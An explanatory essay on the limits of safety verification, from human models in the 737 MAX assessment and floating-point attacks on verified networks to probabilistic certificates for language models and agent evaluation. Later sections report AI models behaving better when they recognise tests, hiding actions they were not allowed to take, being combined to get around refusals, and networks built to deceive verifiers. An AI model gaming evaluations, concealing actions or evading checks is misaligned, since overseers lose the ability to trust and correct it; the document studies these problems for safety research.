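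If a proof represents a person as a set of allowed actions, it must cover every sequence that the set permits. Some are sequences no real person would produce, so the proof may fail for a system that is safe in practice. If the designers shrink the set to avoid this, they may exclude something that people do under stress.

A probability model learned from data can give rare behavior less weight than common behavior. But data from a study may not match ordinary driving, because drivers who expect an alarm probably react faster than drivers three hours into a motorway trip. An average can also hide errors that share a cause. If one type of alarm confuses half of all drivers but makes up only 2% of alarms, drivers can still respond correctly to 99% of alarms.

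Treating a person as a worst-case opponent means widening the set of allowed actions to everything the person could physically do. A proof that holds against such an opponent is the strongest kind, but often none exists. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that guarding against worst-case human decisions can make robots overly conservative. Its method, for racing drivers, doesn't model the driver's intentions and changes the driver's commands as little as possible. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, it requires a machine that can overrule the person, whereas VerticalCAS can only advise.

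### The pilots in the 737 MAX safety assessment

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after their pilots did not respond as the safety assessment had assumed. MCAS, the program that pushed the noses down, was ordinary software, not a neural network. It acted when a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but that it acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

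Boeing rated unintended activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. According to ThePrint, the assumption was that pilots would take one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the four seconds followed accepted standards of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

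Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controls. It left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook and warnings about airspeed and altitude appeared at the same time. Boeing also had evidence that four seconds could be too short for a pilot to respond. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the outcome "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

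The crews who faced the fault behaved in ways that no single delay describes:

- **Lion Air, the day before the first crash:** the pilots took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to stop MCAS, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.
- **Lion Air flight 610:** the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but never cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. They did not fully reverse the last few activations.
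- **Ethiopian Airlines flight 302:** the crew apparently cut the power, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. They apparently restored the power later, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, but in a closed loop they can be much worse. If each activation moves the stabilizer by some amount and the crew reverses 90% of it, ten activations leave the aircraft as far out of balance as a single uncorrected activation. A Boeing employee had warned in a 2016 email that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

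After the first crash, the FAA told crews which procedure to use and let the aircraft keep flying. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 of 100 crews to react successfully within ten seconds, and projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's service life if nobody corrected the flaw. The second crash came four months after the first. One crash cannot disprove the 99% estimate, but the FAA's projection was already alarming, so a better model of pilots might not have changed its decision.

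In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers that assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly to consider every alert a failure might set off, and to limit the harm if pilots respond differently. It asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and to add those methods to its rules. It also called for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound at once. In contract terms, Boeing had written a guarantee for the pilots without checking whether they could meet it in a real failure.

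### Organisations and hazard analysis

The House committee traced the crashes to management as well as engineering. In 2013, for example, Boeing decided not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because it feared higher costs and more demanding certification and training. Most MAX pilots learned that MCAS existed only after the Lion Air crash. A model of the aircraft and its pilots has no variable for such a decision, although the decision affects how the pilots respond.

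Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety depends on this wider system of control. In her view, accidents often happen when every component works as specified but the components interact badly, and the people who need controlling include managers and regulators. MCAS fits this description, since it did what its designers had specified. Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, applied here to MCAS with the benefit of hindsight:

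1. **Name the losses and hazards.** People die if the aircraft descends and the pilots cannot stop it.
2. **Draw the control structure.** MCAS and the pilots control the stabilizer, Boeing controls what the manuals tell the pilots, and the FAA controls what Boeing may sell. The drawing also includes the information that each of them receives in return.
3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each controller, ask when it would be dangerous to act, to fail to act, to act at the wrong time, or to stop too soon or too late. MCAS is dangerous if it lowers the nose when the aircraft is not close to a stall.
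4. **Find out how each could happen.** A single sensor reads 20 degrees too high, pilots have never heard of MCAS, and the result of the 2012 simulator test does not reach the FAA.

In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for a language-model agent that works inside an AI company. He concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. He based that conclusion on one worked example, so we can't tell from it how often STPA finds something new.

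People who want proofs can fairly object that an STPA analysis ends in a list, with no guarantee that the list is complete. Another team might find different scenarios, and neither list would show that the remedies work. A proof has a similar gap, though, because it covers only the hazards that somebody included in the model. The two methods can support each other. Step 3 could produce the requirement "MCAS must not lower the nose when the two sensors disagree", which a verifier could check because it is an input-output property. "Boeing must report slow simulator responses to the FAA" is just as important, but enforcing it takes inspectors and legal penalties.

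### Conversation as a closed loop

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes analyzing conversations with chatbots as closed loops too. A chatbot's reply changes what a person believes and does, and the person's next message becomes the chatbot's next input. In the paper's example, a child asks for help preparing food. The reply "Take a bowl" is harmless in itself, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A check that looks ahead would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

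They define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. With z for the AI's internal representation of the situation, they compute

V(z) = max over the AI's strategies of ( min over the person's allowed strategies of ( min over time of ℓ(z(t)) ) ),

where ℓ is negative if the AI judges that the person may have come to harm. This is the value function used for guards, with the person added as an opponent who may do anything within the allowed set.

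If the set of allowed actions includes everything the child could do, no reply is safe, because the child could microwave a metal bowl even after a clear warning. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let designers exclude reckless behavior, such as knowingly doing something harmful. The set can change during the conversation, so an action that would have been an innocent mistake before a warning can count as reckless after it.

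They also describe a guard that replaces the chatbot's reply if, after that reply, a fallback strategy could no longer keep the person safe. They prove that a conversation which starts in a safe state stays safe with any chatbot and any allowed behaviour. The theorem requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will work, and it applies only to the AI's representation of the situation. If the AI doesn't realise that the bowl is metal, the microwave can catch fire even though every condition of the theorem holds. Their evidence that AI models can recognise such hazards is a few exchanges with GPT-4, which they call anecdotal.

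In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built guards of this kind and tested them in three simulations, in which a language model drives a car, shops online or advises a driver. They trained each guard on outcomes such as collisions and bankruptcy, whereas most existing guards learn from labelled text. Each guard also learns what to do instead of the unsafe action, because refusing to act can be dangerous when a car is heading for an obstacle. The researchers report that their guards detected danger more accurately than existing ones, without making the models worse at their tasks.

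These experiments drop the assumption of a worst-case opponent. When the model advises a driver, Pandya and colleagues treat the driver's response as part of the environment, so the guard learns from the responses that occur in the simulation. This avoids excessive caution, but drivers who respond differently from those in the simulation may be less safe. The guard also learns only an approximation of V, so these are test results, not proofs.

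Recordings of real people could make the model of the person more realistic, but people adapt to the systems they use. In Bajcsy and Fisac's equations, the person's beliefs and intentions change with every exchange. Someone who has received good advice for months may stop checking it, and would then act in ways the early recordings don't contain.

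## Does a proof about a model hold for the real machine?

Even when no camera or person is involved, a proof covers only a mathematical description. For a network checked alone, that description is the function N in exact arithmetic. A closed-loop proof also relies on the plant's equations and on an assumption about when the controller acts, so the real machine can differ from the description in more ways. Rounding seems to matter little for a network that nobody has tampered with, but a different timing assumption can make a proved property false.

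### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

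A property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail when a computer rounds its results. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that small floating-point errors can undermine robustness proofs. They took 64 pictures for which a verifier had proved robustness and dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded. Then they looked for a nearby picture that the network labelled differently when it ran on ordinary software. They tried this with five ways of computing the network's layers and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast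 but less accurate method accounted for 32 of these. On the 32 digit pictures, a verifier with looser bounds avoided the mistake. It proved robustness for 29 of the originals but for none of the dimmed versions.

Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers to deceive verifiers, each with a hidden switch that responds to how the computer rounds. On the same graphics processor with the same software, one network labels 98% of test digits correctly when it receives ten at a time, but only 0.1% when it receives them one at a time. All eight verifiers they tested missed the switch that responds to the number format and the hardest to detect of the three that respond to the order of addition. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network doesn't use it. A verifier could give a valid result if it followed the deployed machine's order of addition and precision, and the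 machine never changed them. That may be practical for a small embedded controller, but many machines change the order from run to run.

To find out how much rounding matters in ordinary networks, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a program that certifies a picture as robust if

m > L · ε.

Here m is the winning label's lead over any other label, ε is the largest allowed change to the picture, and L is the most the lead can shrink per unit of change. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers, at the usual ε of 0.14 to 0.3, and found none among the test pictures. Murray found counterexamples only for changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights so that very large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind. The digit classifier's accuracy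 fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 0.25% of its certificates were now false, as were at least 7.9% of the colour photograph classifier's certificates.

Rounding is therefore a small risk unless the network comes from an untrusted source, in which case the risk is serious. Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead, in simplified form m > L · ε + δ, where δ is a proved limit on the effect of rounding for every picture within ε. The check still takes milliseconds, and it removed few certificates on all the tested models except the one for colour photographs. The theory covers only simple feed-forward networks so far.

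Another remedy is to verify the code that runs on the machine with tools made for ordinary software, but these tools are not ready for the job. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 pieces of network code. On average, they gave the right verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%.

Engineers often convert a network to lower-precision numbers to fit it on a small chip, which changes N more than ordinary rounding does. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that this can change the labels the network gives to inputs near a decision boundary and invalidate the proof. EASA's process addresses this problem by having developers verify the model again after conversion.

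### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a verification contest. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, which changes the problem being checked. Suppose a network computes N(x) = x for inputs from 0 to 1, and the property is that its output never exceeds 1.00005. This property is true, but an input tolerance of 0.0001 allows x = 1.0001, whose output exceeds the limit. One tool could prove the property while another falsified it, and the rules would count both as correct.

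In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample's input against the specification with no tolerance, then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property exactly, the tool that found the counterexample earned full points, and any tool that had reported a proof lost points. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earned full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had reported a proof.

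In the example, the new rule excludes x = 1.0001 but allows x = 1. The output at x = 1 is only 0.00005 short of a violation, so both tools would still earn full points. This kind of disagreement occurred on the cruise-control benchmark.

Removing the output tolerance would create a different error, since the organisers' software might round a genuine counterexample's output to the wrong side of the limit. Their reference run also rounds, so another software version or chip could give a different verdict on a point very close to the limit. Using the same software every time makes the verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on that software. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise.

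Outside a contest, engineers can add a safety margin by proving a slightly stricter property than they need. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing, so the margin has to come from a proved limit on rounding error, like Murray's δ.

### Three ways to model time

Assumptions about time can have much larger effects. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum problem, a network controls the torque on an upside-down pendulum. The pendulum starts 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright, moving further away at up to 0.2 radians per second. Its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s.

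A verifier can assume that the network reads the state every 0.05 s and that the torque stays constant in between, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. It can instead assume continuous feedback, in which the torque follows the state at every instant. Or it can replace continuous motion with jumps, known as Euler steps:

x(k+1) = x(k) + Δt · (rate of change at step k).

The choice changes the result for three of the 12 instances on which Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER:

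| Problem | Sample-and-hold | Continuous feedback | Euler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | proved | falsified | does not hold |
| TORA cart, first controller | proved | proved | does not hold |
| TORA cart, second controller | proved | proved | does not hold |

*The first two columns come from Sasaki and colleagues, the third from Akinwande and colleagues. Starting sets, goals and control periods are the same in both.*

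Under continuous feedback, a pendulum that starts at the largest angle and speed is still outside the permitted range after 0.5 s. The held torque probably does better because it stays at its earlier, higher value for up to 0.05 s.

Euler steps instead fail because each one uses the speed from the start of the step, so a torque affects the angle one step late. Suppose a steady acceleration of 2.25 rad/s² pushes the pendulum back from its worst starting state. After 0.5 s the true angle is 0.994 rad, just inside the limit, but Euler steps put it outside, at 1.022 rad.

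The TORA problem shows how misleading a negative result can be. A cart on a spring, steered by a weight that turns inside it, has to reach a certain combination of position and speed within 5 s. Let r be the square root of position² + speed². In continuous motion, the spring alone leaves r unchanged. An Euler step of 0.5 s multiplies it by

√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12,

as if each step added energy to the cart. The weight can change the cart's speed by at most 0.05 per step, too little to compensate. From every allowed start, r is at least 0.97 after two steps and keeps growing, while no point in the goal has an r above 0.93. At the start and after one step, the cart's position is too far from the goal. *No* controller could therefore meet the requirement in Euler steps, so this failure gives no information about either network. (The two papers write the output scaling of one TORA controller differently,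 but the argument holds for any controller.)

Akinwande and colleagues used the Euler formula that the contest prescribes for discrete time, and they warn that continuous-time results do not automatically carry over. Euler steps simplify verification, but somebody has to check that they are short enough to approximate the plant accurately.

A digital controller normally holds its command, so sample-and-hold is the most realistic of the three models. But the pendulum's proof fails when the torque changes within each 0.05 s interval. A real controller also takes time to compute, and its readings don't arrive exactly on schedule. The method of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues assumes a controller that runs infinitely often so that its proofs can cover unlimited time. Engineers who used such a proof would have to check separately that it still holds at the actual control period.

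### Fitting the plant's equations to measurements

The plant's equations need a check against the machine itself. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) require every measurement from the machine to lie in the set of outputs that the model can reach, a condition called reachset conformance. In its ideal form, the condition is

for every test and every step k, Y_k(machine) ⊆ Y_k(model),

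where Y_k is the set of possible outputs at step k. If the model can never produce an unsafe output, a machine that meets this condition can't either.

A model that predicts a single outcome will almost never match every recorded run. Suppose the equations for the braking car use a deceleration of 8 m/s², but in 99 recorded stops the brakes achieved between 7.4 and 8.3 m/s². Engineers can write the deceleration as 8 + w and let w range from −0.6 to 0.3, the smallest range that covers every stop. The proof then has to hold for every w in that range. The worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25 m to 400/14.8 ≈ 27 m, and the invariant becomes d > v²/14.8.

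Real plants need several such terms, which can change at every step. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, choose all the ranges at once with a linear program. Its constraints require the model to account for every recorded run, and its objective keeps the reachable sets small, because ranges that are too wide can make a proof fail for a safe machine.

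No number of recordings shows that the machine will always stay within the range. If a new stop happens under the same conditions as the 99 recorded ones, the probability that it is weaker than all of them is at most 1%, by the counting argument behind conformal prediction. The linear-program method gives similar probability limits for whole models.

The proof guarantees nothing outside the range. On the wet road where the guard failed, the brakes slow the car at only 5 m/s², so w is −3. Software could detect the mismatch by comparing the measured deceleration with the model's prediction, but only after the car had begun to brake.

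Reachset conformance is enough to transfer a proof that the car never hits anything, but not a proof of every property. Suppose a machine produces either the outputs 1, 1 or the outputs −1, −1, while its model produces either 1, −1 or −1, 1. Both can output 1 or −1 at each step, so the model is reachset conformant. But the property "the output changes sign" holds for every run of the model and no run of the machine. A property that links different moments transfers only if the model can reproduce the machine's whole sequences of outputs, which Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff call trace conformance. Properties of the internal state require simulation conformance, which is stricter still and needs recordings of that state.

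Engineers can also fit a model to each part separately. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that connecting parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves conformance. With five parts that each come in three versions, engineers analyse 15 part models instead of 243 complete systems. If each of the five parts stays within its model with 99% probability, all five do so with a probability of at least 95%. The researchers tried the approach on a test bench for car brakes, where they fitted a model to a hydraulic unit using only its inputs and outputs. When engineers replace a part, they can widen its model's range at once and narrow it after new measurements.

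*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) compares simulation and hardware directly. Its researchers trained a cautious controller for a small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, and applied reachability analysis after training. They then ran 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulation:

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
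|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Safety rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Width of reachable set, speed | 0.019 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
| Width of reachable set, turning rate | 0.087 rad/s | 0.099 rad/s |

The researchers attribute the lower success rate to real-world difficulties such as sensor noise and motor delays. The simulator overestimated how often the robot would succeed but predicted its safety well. Neither safety rate is 100%, so the reachability analysis evidently did not rule out every unsafe run. Because the laboratory matched the simulated layout, the trials also can't show how the robot would behave in a room the model doesn't describe.

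## What do a language model's own properties say about an agent built on it?

In an agent, the neural component is a language model, and the rest of the loop is whatever the model acts on, such as files and web pages. Researchers know much more about models than about agents, because anyone with the weights can run a model on a list of prompts, while an agent works in an open environment.

### From 80,000 parameters to 400 billion

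Language models are transformers, and verifiers can handle only tiny ones. The two- and three-layer transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and label about 60% of test pictures correctly. The winner proved only 123 of 200 properties for them. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers made the transformers shallow and narrow on purpose and replaced one of the usual normalisation steps.

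Attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, is part of the difficulty because it multiplies numbers that all depend on that input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x · x lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that bounds the two factors separately gets a range of −1 to 1. The next layer multiplies these loose ranges again.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the language model Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters. That is about five million times the size of the transformers in the contest.

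For each prompt, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software uses these probabilities to draw a token at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to many replies, and nearly every possible reply has at least a tiny probability. It is almost always false to say that a model never outputs a given reply, so researchers try to bound the probability of a bad reply instead.

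### What a certificate for a language model covers

The probability of a reply s to a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

μ(s) = Π_i M(t_i | p, t_1, …, t_{i−1}).

Given a program that accepts or rejects replies, the quantity of interest is

P = the sum of μ(s) over all replies s that the program accepts.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁶⁰ possible replies of 32 tokens, too many to list when computing P. But a few replies often carry most of the probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to compute guaranteed limits on P by a form of branch and bound.

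Suppose a prompt asks for somebody's private email address, and the program rejects any reply that contains a real one. To keep the numbers simple, we treat an address as one token.

1. One run of the model gives the first token: "Unknown" with probability 0.6, a real address with 0.3, and anything else with 0.1. Nothing is settled yet, so P lies between 0 and 1.
2. A second run shows that a reply starting with "Unknown" ends there with probability 0.9. This complete reply has probability 0.54 and the program accepts it, so P is at least 0.54.
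3. A third run shows that the reply with the address also ends there with probability 0.9. The program rejects this reply, which has probability 0.27, so P is at most 0.73.

The remaining 0.19 is the total probability of the replies not yet examined. BEAVER always works on the most probable unfinished reply next, and its limits are correct no matter when it stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches a given level of detail in fewer runs of the model.

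They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each task they used 300 prompts, which wrapped ordinary test requests in instructions designed to provoke a violation. They call a prompt risky if P is below 0.9 and safe otherwise.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
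| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

*Number of prompts in each category, from Wadhwa and colleagues.*

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxic text, BEAVER showed 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a method that samples replies at random with the same budget. The 300 prompts were a random sample, so the results also support a statistical claim about all the prompts they came from. In a third task, on leaked email addresses, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for every model, with 95% confidence.

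Each certificate covers only one set of weights, one prompt, and replies of at most 32 tokens (16 for email addresses), sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. It guarantees that the probability of a particular program accepting the reply is within the stated limits. A prompt can therefore count as safe even if the program would reject one reply in ten.

That threshold is far too loose for an agent, which may produce 50 replies in one task. If each reply passes with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever came before it, the guaranteed probability that all 50 pass is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A 99% guarantee would require a failure probability of at most about 0.02% per reply. Each web page or file the agent reads also creates a new prompt, which needs its own certificate. Longer replies enlarge the search, which Wadhwa and colleagues name as a limitation.

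Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, look for much rarer replies. They search first where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during known harmful replies, then add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. If the resemblance is misleading, the search finds less, but the sum never exceeds the true probability of a harmful reply.

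In one test by Wadhwa and colleagues, the prompt asked for help with a crime. Random sampling found no harmful reply within a budget of 1,000 tokens, which showed with 95% confidence only that the probability of one was at most 10%. The directed search proved that it was at least 1.3 in a million. By their sampling formula, it would take about 3.7 million harmless replies in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the probability is below one in a million. The directed search gives only a lower limit, so they point out that it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

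A certificate about a set of weights is useful only if those weights produced the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a reply came from a model the provider had committed to. According to Razzaq, the system produces such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor. This is a formal guarantee for a very large model, but it covers only the origin of the text, so a harmful reply gets a valid proof too.

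### Why "harmless" is hard to specify

Both methods for bounding harm rely on somebody else's definition of harm. In three of their four tests, Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms. This rule would flag a refusal that mentions a listed term and miss a dangerous answer that contains none of them. Wadhwa and colleagues used a trained classifier for toxic text, so the classifier's errors became part of the specification. They acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure.

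Better classifiers would help with the errors, but some harm doesn't depend on the text. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never processes.

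No input-output property can allow every legitimate use of a model and forbid every criminal one. Suppose an honest office manager and a criminal make the same request, and the model answers both with the same email y. If the set Y of acceptable outputs includes y, the property allows the crime, and if Y excludes y, the property forbids ordinary office work. A stronger verifier would not change this, because neither the input nor the output contains the information that separates the two cases.

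Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They accept that some content, such as sexual imagery of children, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks that plant instructions in a model's input. Both are major concerns for agents. An agent may also have more of the context than a chatbot does, for instance by opening the link, but a criminal can still give it only the harmless part of a job.

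### Looking inside the model

If nobody can specify good behaviour as a set of texts, perhaps researchers can establish how the model arrives at its replies through interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity. A complete explanation might show, for instance, that a model has no hidden objective, and from that researchers could infer something about replies that nobody has tested.

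Some of this work resembles verification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about a model's attention heads on single inputs and proves that such findings hold for a whole range of similar inputs, such as paraphrases of a sentence. The models are BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards, and knowing what one head does is far from enough to predict what the model will do.

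Large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, so the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

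Lindsey's other reasons come from models in use. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out why, but the models' written reasoning is becoming less helpful. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, its answer may not follow that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models and used BEAVER to check the answers that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. Someone who approved an agent's actions after reading its plan could miss such cases.

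Anthropic's team now builds tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses monitors based on them. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Such a monitor is more like a guard than a proof about the model, because it checks what happens during a particular run.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether models stay safe when somebody uses two of them together. The task was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They made 300 examples from 100 programming questions, with three possible flaws for each. A capable model that refused harmful requests did the difficult, harmless part of the work, and a less capable model that usually complied did the easy, harmful part.

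| Weaker model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

*Success rates, from Jones and colleagues. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded. "Alone" includes splitting the task into parts for the same model.*

The 43% is the largest gain in the experiment. Two of the weaker models already succeeded on their own about a quarter of the time, so calling them safe is questionable. GPT-4, rather than security experts, evaluated the results, and all the models are now old.

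"Safe" also covers two different properties here. Claude 3 Opus refused, and produced only harmless code throughout. Llama 2 70B was safe only because it couldn't write a good enough program, which stopped being true once its input contained one. In contract terms, its guarantee assumed that nobody would give it a finished solution. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations of models, and repeating the tests as new models come out.

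### The same model in a chat, a browser and a test

A model can behave differently as an agent than as a chatbot, even when no second model is involved. In 2024, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues gave models 100 harmful tasks, both as chatbots and as agents that control a web browser. Models that refused as chatbots often went ahead as agents. When people also reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. The rewording accounts for some of these attempts, and the agents did not necessarily complete the tasks they attempted. Still, a refusal rate measured in chats is a poor estimate of an agent's refusal rate. Chat tests leave out the tool descriptions and web pages that an agent reads, and the clicks and commands that it produces.

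Tests of agents have their own weakness if the model can distinguish them from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then acts differently. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case study. During safety tests, that model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good results had partly depended on that recognition.

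Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but treats the rest like real tasks. The tests will show misbehaviour in 0.2% of cases, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. Counting how often a model mentions being tested won't reliably correct for this either, since Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

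A BEAVER certificate doesn't have this problem for the prompt it covers, because the model's probabilities are the same whenever it receives exactly that text. The problem arises when somebody assumes the certified prompts are typical of those the agent will receive in deployment.

### What carries over from the model

This is also the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Given the same weights and input, a language model produces the same probabilities in every product built on it, apart from small rounding differences. A true statement about its behaviour on some set of inputs therefore stays true inside any agent, as long as the developer doesn't retrain the model or change how the software samples tokens. The surrounding system determines which inputs occur and what effects the outputs can have.

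A model's faults carry over to agents in the same way. If a model tends to write insecure code, every coding agent that uses it starts with that tendency, and each developer has to catch the insecure code separately. Fixing the model once usually takes less work. Some faults are also hard to catch from outside the model. Permission rules can stop an agent from sending a file, but they can't easily reveal that it is deliberately doing its permitted work badly.

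Cullen O'Keefe takes this middle position in *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. The two pieces differ less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing and aligning models has some use but say safety has to be much broader. They want most defences against misuse to be placed where the harm would occur, such as in email scanners, and model tests to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

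*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions about models that matter for almost any agent: whether the model deliberately underperforms in important situations, whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to, and whether it is solving the task or exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Steinhardt proposes training another AI system on a large number of experiments with the model, so that it can turn such questions into testable criteria and find relevant cases. This research plan would produce evidence rather than proofs, but the questions are better targets than "harmless output" because the answers depend much less on who is using the model.

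### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Under the Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system, but it becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them and tell developers who build on them what the models can and cannot do. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The rules for high-risk systems depend largely on a system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

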